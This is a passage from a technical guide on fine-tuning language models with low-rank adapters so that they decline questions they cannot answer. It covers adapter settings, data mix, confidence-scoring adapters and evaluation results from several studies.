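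The results on real models are consistent with this. In three runs with the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8 and accuracy from 43 to 69 per cent, while the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 94 per cent and a Brier score of 0.05.

These figures are good evidence that the models didn't collapse, but weaker evidence that they learned to give wrong answers lower confidence. A model that is right 69 per cent of the time and always reports 0.69 would have a Brier score of 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21. At 94 per cent accuracy, always reporting 0.94 would give 0.06. If the published accuracies and Brier scores cover the same questions, the trained models' Brier scores are about what a constant report would give, and most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. An AUROC for the reported confidence would directly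 test how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

In these tests, Che and colleagues used a linear probe to read the model's confidence from its internal state before the answer began, rather than having the model state it in words. They didn't test whether the same reward would teach a model to write a reliable percentage in its reply.

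## Setting up a low-rank adapter for abstention

Most of the training described so far can run on a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original model untouched. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that transform the signals passing through each layer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every grid. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

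W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Qwen2.5-7B represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 3,584 numbers. With a rank r of 16, A reduces this list to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 to the size of W's output. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only A and B.

Passing the correction through 16 numbers is probably only a mild limit when a model is learning when to reply "I don't know", because the model already contains some signal of which questions it can answer correctly. The same limit would be severe for learning a new language.

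### Counting the parameters

If W has n inputs and m outputs, the adapter needs r(m + n) trainable numbers instead of mn. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, used rank 16 on the four attention matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, which control how each word draws on the words before it:

| Matrix | Inputs → outputs | Adapter parameters at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 3,584 → 3,584 | 114,688 |
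| Key | 3,584 → 512 | 65,536 |
| Value | 3,584 → 512 | 65,536 |
| Output | 3,584 → 3,584 | 114,688 |
| Total per layer | | 360,448 |

Over 28 layers this comes to 10,092,544 adapter parameters, or 0.13 per cent of the model's 7.6 billion. Each layer also has three larger feed-forward matrices, which process each word separately. Adapting each one adds another 360,448 parameters, so adapting all seven matrices in every layer takes about 40.4 million, or 0.53 per cent.

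### What an adapter saves

At two bytes per number, the 10.1 million parameters fit in a file of about 20 megabytes, while a full copy of the model takes 15.2 gigabytes. The adapter also reduces the memory needed for training. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every trained parameter. With two bytes for the weight, two for the gradient and eight for the averages, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B needs about 91 gigabytes. Training the attention adapter needs 15.2 gigabytes for the frozen model and about 0.12 for the adapter. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate values the model computes, which grows with the length and number of examples.

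The saving in computation is smaller, at just under a third according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines. For a square matrix W of width N, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back and N² to work out how W should change. An adapter of rank r skips the last step but adds 6Nr multiplications for its own matrices. With N = 3,584 and r = 16, it needs 67.6 per cent as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

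Quantising the base model cuts memory further. QLoRA, the best-known method, stores each frozen weight in 4 bits and converts it back to higher precision when its layer is used. The adapter stays in higher precision. If every weight took 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B would shrink from 15.2 to 3.8 gigabytes, though common tools leave some layers at 16 bits. Training doesn't get faster, because the conversions take time.

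Quantisation can also change which questions a model gets right or declines. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether open models follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Running one of them, OLMo 3 7B, in 8 bits instead of 16 lowered its score by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who plans to use a quantised model should therefore quantise it before sorting questions into known and unknown.

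### How adapters compare with full fine-tuning

The evidence here comes from tasks other than abstention. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 prompt-and-reply pairs in one setting and 20 billion tokens in the other. Adapters learned less of the new material but preserved more of the model's existing abilities.

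On smaller datasets, adapters learn nearly as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that the two matched on small and medium instruction datasets when the adapters covered all layers and had a suitable learning rate. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine models on four business datasets of 5,000 examples each. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but adapters achieved a median of 98 per cent of its improvement. Both groups work for companies that sell fine-tuning services, so they benefit if cheap training looks good, but they also published the small gaps they found.

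A low-rank adapter suits abstention training because the model needs to learn only a small change in behavior and has many existing abilities that training could damage. But even a tiny adapter can make the model less willing to answer questions in general, so keeping the adapter small does not guarantee that the model won't over-abstain.

For reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found that an adapter of rank 1 learned as well as full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. They explain that the model learns roughly one bit from a reply with a single reward at the end, however long the reply is. Che and colleagues updated every weight in the runs where their models stopped answering, so it is not known whether a model trained with an adapter would also stop answering.

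### Settings used in abstention studies

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari trained models to decline to answer when memory compression had removed the evidence from a supplied text, which is different from failing to recall a fact. Moon used factual questions. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) describes two adapters for a model that answers questions about images, one for hidden objects and one for changes of viewpoint.

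| Study | Matrices | Rank | α | Learning rate | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari | Four attention | 16 | 32 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ | About 2,600 |
| Moon | All seven | 16 | 32 | 10⁻⁴ | 9,104, from 2,276 questions |
| *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, hidden objects | All in the language part | 16 | 32 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,200 |
| *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, viewpoint | All in the language part | 16 | 32 | 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 |

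The agreement on rank and α is limited evidence for those settings, because they are common defaults that the studies may not have compared with alternatives. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari compared three learning rates. For most other choices, the comparisons come from other tasks.

### Which matrices, and what rank

The original LoRA work adapted only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found this clearly worse than adapting the feed-forward matrices, even with a similar number of parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 (0.25 billion parameters) performed worse than feed-forward adapters of rank 128 (0.24 billion). Adapting both sets of matrices was no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. Adapting all seven matrices is therefore the safer default, although an attention-only adapter did reduce hallucination in Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari's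 study. They did not test whether also adapting the three feed-forward matrices would have helped.

Rank matters less than it might seem. O'Neill and colleagues kept α at 32 and compared ranks from 8 to 128 with a rank of 64:

| Rank | Change in validation loss compared with rank 64 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 worse |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 worse |
| 32 | 0.001 to 0.003 worse |
| 128 | Between 0.0008 better and 0.0004 worse |

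A loss that is 0.006 higher means the model gives each correct token about 0.6 per cent less probability, on average. The researchers didn't retune the learning rate for each rank, so the learning rate may partly explain even these small gaps.

The number of training tokens gives a rough estimate of the capacity an adapter needs. Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimate that memorising training text takes around 1 bit per token. Four thousand replies of 20 tokens each would need about 80,000 bits, while the 10.1-million-parameter adapter could hold about 20 million, so rank 16 should be ample for short answers and abstentions. Rank 32 or 64 is more worth trying for long explanatory replies, like those of Becker and colleagues.

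### α and the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves A and B, and α multiplies the effect of that movement. Dividing α by r makes the first steps about equally large at any rank, so their size depends mainly on the product of α and the learning rate. It is simplest to fix α at 32 and tune only the learning rate. At rank 64, O'Neill and colleagues found that α values of 16 and 64 were both slightly worse than 32.

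For general tasks they recommend a learning rate of 10⁻³, which gave a loss within 0.01 of the best across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. This is ten times the rate Moon used with the same α. Thinking Machines instead recommends about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, or perhaps 15 times for runs under about 100 steps.

A lower rate may still be wise for abstention. The same short apology appears in a large share of the examples, so the model learns it quickly, and large steps could make the model more likely to give it after every kind of question. This is a guess. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari used 2 × 10⁻⁴, the highest rate they tested, for an adapter trained on more varied data. *Second Guess* (2026), a study of abstention in small models, used the same rate with rank 32. A sensible search would include at least one higher value, such as 4 × 10⁻⁴, but stay well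 below 3 × 10⁻³, where O'Neill and colleagues saw training become unstable.

Tuning the learning rate is a better use of time than trying newer versions of LoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested nine variants against plain LoRA on four kinds of task. Once each method had a suitable learning rate, their best results were within 1 to 2 per cent of one another. Of 64 earlier studies they examined, 46 had kept the learning rate fixed, so some of the reported advantages may have come from a rate that happened to suit the new method.

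### How many examples, and in what mix

A few thousand examples are a reasonable start, since every adapter in the table above used fewer than 10,000. Adding questions is better than making more passes through the same ones. O'Neill and colleagues found that going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in every experiment. But after about two passes, validation loss rose and the models became worse at following general instructions.

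The share of unknown questions in the training set affects how often the trained model declines. Suppose the model gets 70 per cent of realistic questions right, and one question looks 60 per cent likely to be known, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Training on equal numbers of known and unknown questions multiplies those odds by 3/7, to about 0.64 to 1. The question now looks only 39 per cent likely to be known, and a model that has learned the training mix will decline it.

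It is therefore best to keep the labels close to their natural proportions, unless one becomes so rare that the model gets very few examples of it. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari kept the rarer label at 30 per cent or more of their training set. Without such a minimum, a set can become very lopsided. Moon trained on each question under several instructions, and under one that required at least 90 per cent confidence, only 3.3 per cent of OLMo's examples contained an answer.

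Ordinary requests, such as summaries, jokes and code, should show the model where the new behaviour doesn't apply. They may also help prevent refusals like those Becker and colleagues' model gave to creative-writing tasks. The best share of ordinary requests for an abstention adapter is uncertain, so a quarter is only a starting point. The original model's own replies, once checked, are the safest targets for these requests too.

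For factual answers, Moon trained the model on the first 32 tokens of its own reply and left out the marker that ends a reply. The model learns to start answering as it did before, without learning to stop after 32 tokens.

### Loss on the reply, and a penalty for drift

The training loss should cover only the reply, as it did in Moon's runs and in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*. Otherwise, with a 40-token question and a 5-token answer, most of the training signal would come from predicting the question, which teaches the model nothing about when to decline.

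A drift penalty adds to this loss the KL divergence that reinforcement learning uses to keep a model close to its starting point:

L = L_reply + β Σᵥ p₀(v) ln[p₀(v)/p(v)],

where p₀(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the original and adapted models give to v as the next token. The sum is zero when the two agree. Suppose the original model starts its answer to a known question with the right word 90 per cent of the time and with "I" the other 10. If the adapter changes these to 88 and 12, the sum is 0.002. If it changes them to 60 and 40, the sum is 0.23.

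The penalty should apply only to known questions and ordinary requests. The original model guesses on unknown questions, so applying the penalty there would pull the adapted model back towards guessing. With an adapter, computing the penalty takes little extra memory, because switching the adapter off gives p₀ without loading a second model, but each training step needs an extra forward pass. In supervised training, it makes sense to start without the penalty and add it if the model loses other abilities.

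### Merging, switching and combining

After training, a developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once and save the result as an ordinary model. As Lee and colleagues point out, a merged adapter adds no delay when the model runs. Keeping the adapter separate slows the model a little, but the developer can switch it off, replace it or compare answers with and without it. A server can also hold many adapters for one base model and use a different one for each request.

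Switching the adapter on and off is the better choice during testing and for products that need abstention only in some places, such as on a medical search page but not in a story generator. Merging the adapter into the base model suits a finished model with one fixed behaviour.

When an adapter is merged into a quantised model, rounding can erase the adapter's changes. If neighbouring 4-bit values lie 0.01 apart and the adapter moves a weight by 0.002, rounding will often return the weight to its old value. Merging into the original 16-bit weights avoids this, but those weights differ slightly from the ones the adapter was trained with. Either way, the merged model needs testing again.

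Adding both corrections to W lets two adapters run together. Two corrections of rank 16 amount to one of rank 32 or less, but the behaviours may interfere. If a legal adapter teaches the model new facts, an abstention adapter trained without it may make the model decline questions it could answer with both adapters. The safest order is to merge the legal adapter first, retest which questions the model can answer, and then train the abstention adapter on the result. Another option is to train both parts together. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes such a composite for a financial task, with separate modules for labels and reasoning and a fixed total rank divided between them.

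### An example recipe

This recipe is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering factual questions from memory:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the level of quantisation that the finished system will use.
2. Collect questions with reliable answers, and remove any that closely match a test question. Moon's filter looked for identical wording, a shared run of 13 words, or at least half of all the words in common.
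3. Sample ten answers to each question. Label it known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and drop the rest. This suits a penalty of about 1 point per error. For a penalty of 3, use at least nine right for known and at most six right for unknown.
4. Choose 3,000 labelled questions in roughly natural proportions, with neither label below 30 per cent. Pair known questions with one of the model's own correct answers, and unknown ones with a few variations on "I don't know the answer to that".
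5. Add 1,000 ordinary requests with the original model's checked replies.
6. Train with the settings below, saving a copy every quarter of a pass.
7. Set aside 500 further questions in natural proportions, and keep the copy that scores best on them under the chosen penalty.

The lowest validation loss is a poor guide in the last step because the decision to answer or decline makes up only a small part of the loss. After the first word or two of a fixed apology, the remaining words are almost certain, so the loss mostly measures how well the model predicts the wording of its answers.

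| Setting | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | All seven | Used for abstention; compared only on other tasks |
| Rank and α | 16 and 32 | Used for abstention; compared only on other tasks |
| Learning rate | Try 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4 × 10⁻⁴ | First three compared on abstention |
| Batch size | 16 examples per step | Used for abstention |
| Passes through the data | One, or two at most | Limit carried over from other tasks |
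| Loss | Reply only | Used for abstention |
| Ordinary requests | A quarter of the data | Untested starting point |
| Drift penalty | None at first | Idea carried over from reinforcement learning |

With 4,000 examples and 16 per step, one pass through the data takes 250 steps. A single data-centre graphics card is enough. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari did all their training and testing on one Nvidia H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory.

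Before training, the developer should save the original model's answers and confidence scores, and record how well it performs when a prompt allows it to decline. The developer should also check that the adapted model gives the same outputs as the original while B is still zero, because any difference means the set-up contains a mistake. Printing the tokens that count towards the loss for a few examples will show whether they include the question by accident.

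After training, the first step is to compare each of the adapted model's answers with the original model's, which is the basis for the prudence and over-conservativeness scores. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) splits its test questions the same way. Repeating the test with an instruction never to abstain shows whether the model has lost knowledge or only become less willing to answer.

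The developer should also test ordinary requests, instruction following and mathematics. Moon used 200 school maths problems. At 80 per cent accuracy, that gives a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a moderate loss could go unnoticed. A thousand questions would cut the margin to about 2.5 points. The developer should test small changes to the prompt as well, because adding one line asking for a short reply undid most of the abstention in Moon's main adapter.

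Finally, someone should read a sample of replies from each saved copy, because an automatic grader would record gibberish only as a wrong answer. In some of their runs, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari read five answers at each save to catch replies such as "Acfairs", which one of their adapters had produced.

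## What adapter training has achieved

Researchers have trained adapters both to score a model's answers and to change them. If a model says the capital of Burkina Faso is "Ouagadougou", a scoring adapter might give that answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, and the developer sets the rule for whether to show an answer with that score. An adapter that changes answers makes the model write "I don't know" where it used to write "Bamako". Scoring is less likely to harm the model's other abilities, because the developer can switch the adapter off while the model writes its answer.

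### Scoring an answer after the model has written it

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained scoring adapters for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They had the models answer about 20,000 questions from 16 public datasets and graded the answers right or wrong, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for the free-text answers. In a check on five subjects, a model's accuracy under GPT-3.5 Turbo's grading differed from its accuracy under human grading by 8.7 points on average, compared with 16.8 points for string matching.

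They compared three ways of learning a confidence score from the grades:

- A probe reads the frozen model's final layer after the question and answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is right.
- LoRA uses the same kind of probe but adds an adapter, so that training can also change the features the probe reads.
- LoRA with a prompt asks in words whether the answer is correct, and takes the confidence from the probabilities the model gives to "no" and "yes".

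The adapters had rank 8 and α of 32, and were trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ with the base model in 8 bits. Training ran for 10,000 steps of 32 examples each, or at least 16 passes through the data. That much repetition would be risky if the adapter generated the replies, but the original model still generates them.

On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, even the probe beat the untrained methods. Without the answer options, good results required an adapter, and adding the prompt helped further. When asked to state their confidence, untrained models ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods did, but their percentages were poorly calibrated. Measuring agreement among ten sampled answers could give good calibration but ranked answers badly. Larger and newer models didn't close the gap. With prompting alone, the best model tested still ranked its answers much less well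 than the weakest trained model.

Training on about 1,000 graded answers was enough to beat the untrained baselines, and worked almost as well as training on 20,000. Performance kept improving with more data, but more slowly after about 5,000 examples. A small team could grade 1,000 short answers by hand, which would avoid GPT-3.5's grading errors.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied a drift penalty to the words of the answer. They measured drift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

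JSD(p‖q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m = ½(p + q),

because the ordinary KL divergence worked less well in either direction. The table gives averages over the six models:

| Training | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drift penalty | 29.9% | 0.702 |
| With the drift penalty | 10.8% | 0.716 |

The penalty cut the calibration error by almost two-thirds but hardly improved the ranking, so it matters mainly for products that show users a percentage.

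### New subjects and other models' answers

The adapters' confidence scores were about as good on MMLU's social science questions as on the rest, although the training data contained almost no social science. An adapter trained on multiple-choice questions also scored free-text answers better than a probe trained on free-text answers did. On SelfAware, the adapters gave unanswerable questions lower confidence than prompting without training did, even though they were trained mainly on questions with known answers.

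A harder test used 62 easy programming problems, a type of task absent from the training data:

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained prompt → adapter | Calibration error, untrained prompt → adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 0.569 → 0.800 | 41.0% → 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.662 → 0.851 | 70.2% → 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.471 → 0.702 | 52.7% → 56.1% |

The ranking improved for all three models, but calibration improved only for Mistral 7B. Llama's AUROC depends on two correct solutions, so it could easily be luck. Its calibration error implies that the adapter's average confidence in Llama's answers was roughly 50 per cent, although Llama solved only 3 per cent of the problems. A developer who moves such an adapter to a new kind of task should grade some answers from that task and reset the threshold.

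An adapter could predict errors from how well an answer fits its question, or just from which topics the model tends to get wrong. To test this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the models' answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so that the grades matched only the questions. This adapter did about as well as a probe, but much worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. Much of the score therefore seems to reflect how hard the question is, and the rest depends on the answer.

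Mistral 7B was also better than Llama 2 7B at ranking Llama 2 7B's answers by how likely they were to be correct. Mistral has no access to Llama's internal state, so something else must explain its success. Mistral is the stronger model, so it may answer more of the questions correctly itself. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that one strong open model could score the answers of many others, including closed commercial models, given a small set of graded answers.

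They then tested whether people use such scores. They recruited 181 people online and gave each 60 MMLU questions. Most participants saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct with a confidence score beside it. When the scores came from a trained adapter, people accepted high-confidence answers more often and low-confidence answers less often. They generally ignored randomly generated scores.

Showing participants better confidence scores didn't noticeably raise their average accuracy, though the weakest participants benefited most. Each version of the test had only about 20 participants, too few to detect a modest improvement. Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could judge the model's reliability without the scores. The study didn't test what happens when a system withholds doubtful answers.

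### Scoring adapters as a software component

IBM has released scoring adapters for its open model Granite 3.2 8B. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes one that gives a certainty score to an answer, or to a question the model has not yet answered, at one of ten levels from 5 to 95 per cent. Another reads a question with its supporting documents and outputs "answerable" or "unanswerable". The application then decides what to do with either result, such as searching again or declining to answer.

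The certainty adapter gives a low score to replies such as "I don't know" because they don't correctly answer the question. An application that hides low-scoring replies should therefore check for honest abstentions first, so that it doesn't hide those too.

IBM trained this adapter to imitate a separate calibration program, built with a 2024 method by Shen and colleagues. *Activated LoRA* (2025), which tests a faster kind of adapter on the same task, measures error as the distance between the adapter's scores and that program's scores. A low error shows that the adapter imitates the program well, but the adapter would also copy any mistakes the program makes, and this measure would not detect them.

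### HonestyBench and scoring before the answer

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, trained adapters to produce a confidence score before the model answers, so that a system can decline or look something up without writing a reply first. They also released HonestyBench, a collection of ten factual question sets. Five supply 567,647 training questions and 37,904 test questions. The other five supply 32,805 test questions from sources the adapters weren't trained on.

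For each question, the model wrote one main answer at temperature 0 and 20 samples at temperature 1. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then judged whether each sample agreed with the main answer and whether it was correct. Ni and colleagues use these judgements in a two-stage method called EliCal:

1. In the agreement stage, the adapter learns to predict the share of samples that agree with the main answer. This needs no answer key, so it can use all 567,647 questions.
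2. In the correctness stage, the adapter learns to predict the share of samples that are right. This needs an answer key, but only for a small set of questions.

If a model wrongly answered "Bamako" every time, its target would be 1 in the agreement stage and 0 in the correctness stage. The correctness stage can therefore lower the score for a mistake that the model repeats.

The adapter has rank 8 and α of 16, and covers every linear layer. A single linear output reads the final layer at the last token of the question and produces the score ĉ. Both stages minimise its average squared distance from the target c,

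L = (1/N) Σᵢ (ĉᵢ − cᵢ)².

The table gives the AUROC on questions from the five training sources, then on questions from the other five:

| Method | Questions with an answer key | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples, no training | 0 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Agreement stage only | 0 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
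| Correctness stage only | 1,000 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.80 |
| Both stages (EliCal) | 1,000 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.84 |
| Correctness stage only | All | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.87 / 0.86 |

With correct answers to only 1,000 questions, EliCal performed nearly as well as training with answers to every question. Ni and colleagues report about 98 per cent of full performance, but this slightly overstates the result because an uninformative score already has an AUROC of 0.5. On questions from the training sources, EliCal achieved 95 per cent of the improvement over 0.5 that training with all the answers achieved for Qwen2.5-7B, and 89 per cent for Llama 3 8B.

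On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two stages together worked better than either alone. Qwen2.5-7B often repeated the same wrong answer, and agreement among its samples gave an AUROC of only 0.55. The agreement stage reproduced this weakness, with an AUROC of 0.54. Adding the correctness stage with 1,000 questions raised it to 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the correctness stage alone.

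EliCal's results were weaker on Llama 3 8B. On five of the ten test sets, comparing 20 samples ranked the model's answers better than EliCal did with 1,000 labelled questions. But comparing samples requires generating 21 replies for each user question, while EliCal needs only one pass over the question.

EliCal reduces the need for answer keys more than the need for computing. It generates 21 replies to each training question, or almost 12 million per model. Much of this seems unnecessary, because using two samples instead of 20 in the agreement stage gave practically the same result. That would cut the total to about 1.7 million. The correctness stage also uses 20 graded samples per question, so 1,000 questions require 20,000 graded samples, compared with Kapoor and colleagues' 1,000 graded answers.

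EliCal's scores were well calibrated too. With 1,000 labelled questions, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 5 percentage points on the training sources and 6 on other sources. Thermometer, the 2024 method by Shen and colleagues, did almost as well at 6 and 7 points, but its AUROC was only 0.59 and 0.64. It mostly lowered every confidence score towards the model's average accuracy.

The figures for the training sources may be slightly too high, because Ni and colleagues used those test questions to choose which saved version of each adapter to report. The five other sets avoid this problem and give similar results. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, EliCal did better than training on correctness alone, even when both used every label. This suggests that learning from agreement helps the score transfer to an unfamiliar format.

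Ni and colleagues chose LoRA over full fine-tuning to protect the model's ability to answer. They cite Yang and colleagues' finding that updating every weight for honesty can reduce accuracy, but did not test this themselves. Part of the loss Yang and colleagues found came from the model declining questions it could have answered, which a scoring adapter can't cause. The protection also comes largely from using the original model for the answers, so a separate, fully fine-tuned copy used only for scoring would protect them equally well, but would require storing a second model. Ni and colleagues got worse scores when they trained only the linear output, without the adapter, which agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' results for free-text questions.

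### An adapter that declines when evidence has gone

The adapter that Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari described in August 2026 changes what the model says. As a language model reads a long text, it stores numbers for each token in a key-value cache. Compression saves space by deleting the entries that look least important, which sometimes include those for the one phrase that answers the user's question. When compression removed the name of the person who founded the distributor of the film *UHF*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered "Kevin Smith" instead of the correct "Mike Medavoy".

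Each training question comes from MuSiQue and requires two facts from a supplied text. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari located each fact's short answer phrase and checked how much of it survived compression. If at least 80 per cent of both phrases survived, the training target was the answer. If less than 30 per cent of either survived, the target was a fixed statement that the context doesn't determine the answer. They dropped the cases in between.

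Some of these labels are wrong, because an answer phrase can remain after the words that connect it to the question are gone. GPT-5 checked 200 examples labelled as answerable and judged that 55 no longer contained enough evidence. More than a quarter of the examples labelled as answerable may therefore have trained the model to guess.

In the main test, the model received the surviving words as an ordinary prompt. Evidence was missing in 366 of the 463 test cases. In those cases, the adapter reduced confident wrong answers from 232 to 7. A separately trained adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced them from 228 to 10.

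The adapter caused the model to decline few answerable questions in this test. Of the 97 cases where the evidence remained in the text, the original model answered 47 correctly and the adapted model 54. With half of the text left, the adapted model declined 7 of the 22 answerable questions, compared with 5 for the original. With 80 per cent left, it declined 2 of 69, compared with 12. At that level, the original model declined 49 per cent of the answerable questions when it was simply told to decline if evidence was missing.

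The researchers also scored each model on the share of cases in which it either answered an answerable question correctly or declined an unanswerable one. The adapter raised this share from 0.32 to 0.86. But they found that a rule that declines whenever less than 80 per cent of the text remains, regardless of its content, scores 0.93. The published counts give 0.93 only if all 69 answerable questions that the rule doesn't decline are counted as correct. The original model answered 36 of them correctly, and counting only those would give the rule 0.86, the same as the adapter. Either way, the overall score can't show whether the adapter responds to the evidence or just to how much text is missing.

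A test that kept the amount of text the same provides better evidence. For 22 answerable questions, the researchers kept either the half of the text that the compressor rated most important or the half it rated least important. An adapter trained on text from three different compressors answered 14 questions correctly from the important half and declined all 22 when given the other half. In another test, the researchers replaced only the answer phrases with other words from the text, and the share of questions that this adapter declined rose from 17 to 57 per cent. The adapter therefore responds to missing evidence, but it still answered 43 per cent of the questions after the answers were removed.

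When tested on a compressor called SnapKV, an adapter trained on three compressors gained 0.53 on the overall score, while an adapter trained on one other compressor gained 0.21. An adapter trained on text with randomly deleted words did about as well as the three-compressor adapter on the main test and carried over to SnapKV better than the single-compressor adapter did. Training on one compressor seems to have taught the model to recognise that compressor's gaps as well as the missing evidence.

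The single-compressor adapter also worked on texts up to four times as long as the longest in training. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari tested it on RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long passages, at lengths of up to 16,000 tokens. The share of questions answered with a hallucination fell by 36 to 43 percentage points at every length. How often the adapter declined to answer still depended heavily on how much text was missing. At 16,000 tokens, it declined 67 to 76 per cent of the questions with missing evidence when a fifth or less of the text remained, but only 11 per cent when half remained and none when 80 per cent remained.

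Answering from a real compressed cache, with entries deleted, proved harder than answering from a shortened prompt. The original model answered only 4 of the 97 answerable questions correctly from the cache, and an adapter trained in that setting on three compressors answered 24. With 80 per cent of the cache left, this adapter answered 22 of 69 questions correctly, got 21 wrong and declined 26. The mixed adapter had answered 45 of the same 69 correctly from a prompt containing only the surviving words. Developers who use compression should therefore expect to lose far more correct answers than the main test suggests.

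### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Very few studies directly compare adapters with full fine-tuning for abstention. Kapoor, Ni and Khodabandehlou and their colleagues trained only adapters, and Yang and colleagues used only full fine-tuning. Their results can't be compared directly because the models, questions and labels all differ.

The closest comparison comes from Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*. They fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on collections of documents, then tested whether the probability a model gave to its own words showed which answers were right. They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, but trained neither version to abstain or report confidence, so the confidence score was a by-product of learning the documents.

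Their design also limits what the comparison can show. In two of the five combinations of model and dataset, an automatic check cancelled the adapter's training to protect the model's general abilities, so the "LoRA" result there comes from the original model. In the other three, training raised the F1 score on questions answered from memory by only 0.01 to 0.03. The AUROC of the confidence score ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across the combinations, and the score was weak both before and after training.

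*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on a related task, deciding whether a user's prompt is safe. The result may not carry over to abstention, because a model can learn to recognise dangerous prompts without learning which facts it knows. The paper also reviews more general comparisons, including one in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning across more than 100 tasks on T5-base, a small model. It cites a 2022 finding that earlier reports of equal performance used the same data to choose a saved version of the model and to measure its performance, which can make a method look better than it is.

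That criticism also applies to some of the abstention results. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari chose their settings using the same 463 cases on which they report results, and Ni and colleagues did the same with the test questions from their training sources. In a reassuring check on 100 cases not used to choose the settings, confident wrong answers fell from 59 to 1 among the 85 cases that lacked evidence.

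If abstention follows the pattern that *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* describes for code and mathematics, an adapter might separate known from unknown questions less accurately than full fine-tuning would, but do less damage to the model's other abilities. A fair test would train the same model with each method on the same labels, tune the learning rate for each, and compare risk at the same coverage. It would also measure accuracy when the model has to answer every question.

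## When training goes wrong: over-abstention, poor transfer and later loss

Abstention training can fail in ways the training loss doesn't show. The model may decline questions it can answer, keep guessing on kinds of question that the training data left out, or go back to guessing after someone fine-tunes it for another task. Held-out questions from the same source as the training data will expose excessive declining, but to find the other two problems, a developer has to test the model on other kinds of question and retest it after later fine-tuning.

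### Opposite labels and shifting knowledge

Over-abstention reduces correct answers on questions that the model used to get right, and the over-conservativeness score measures this. It can be caused by a strict threshold for counting a question as known, too many abstentions in the training set, or a heavy penalty for errors. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes two further causes, called static conflict and dynamic conflict.

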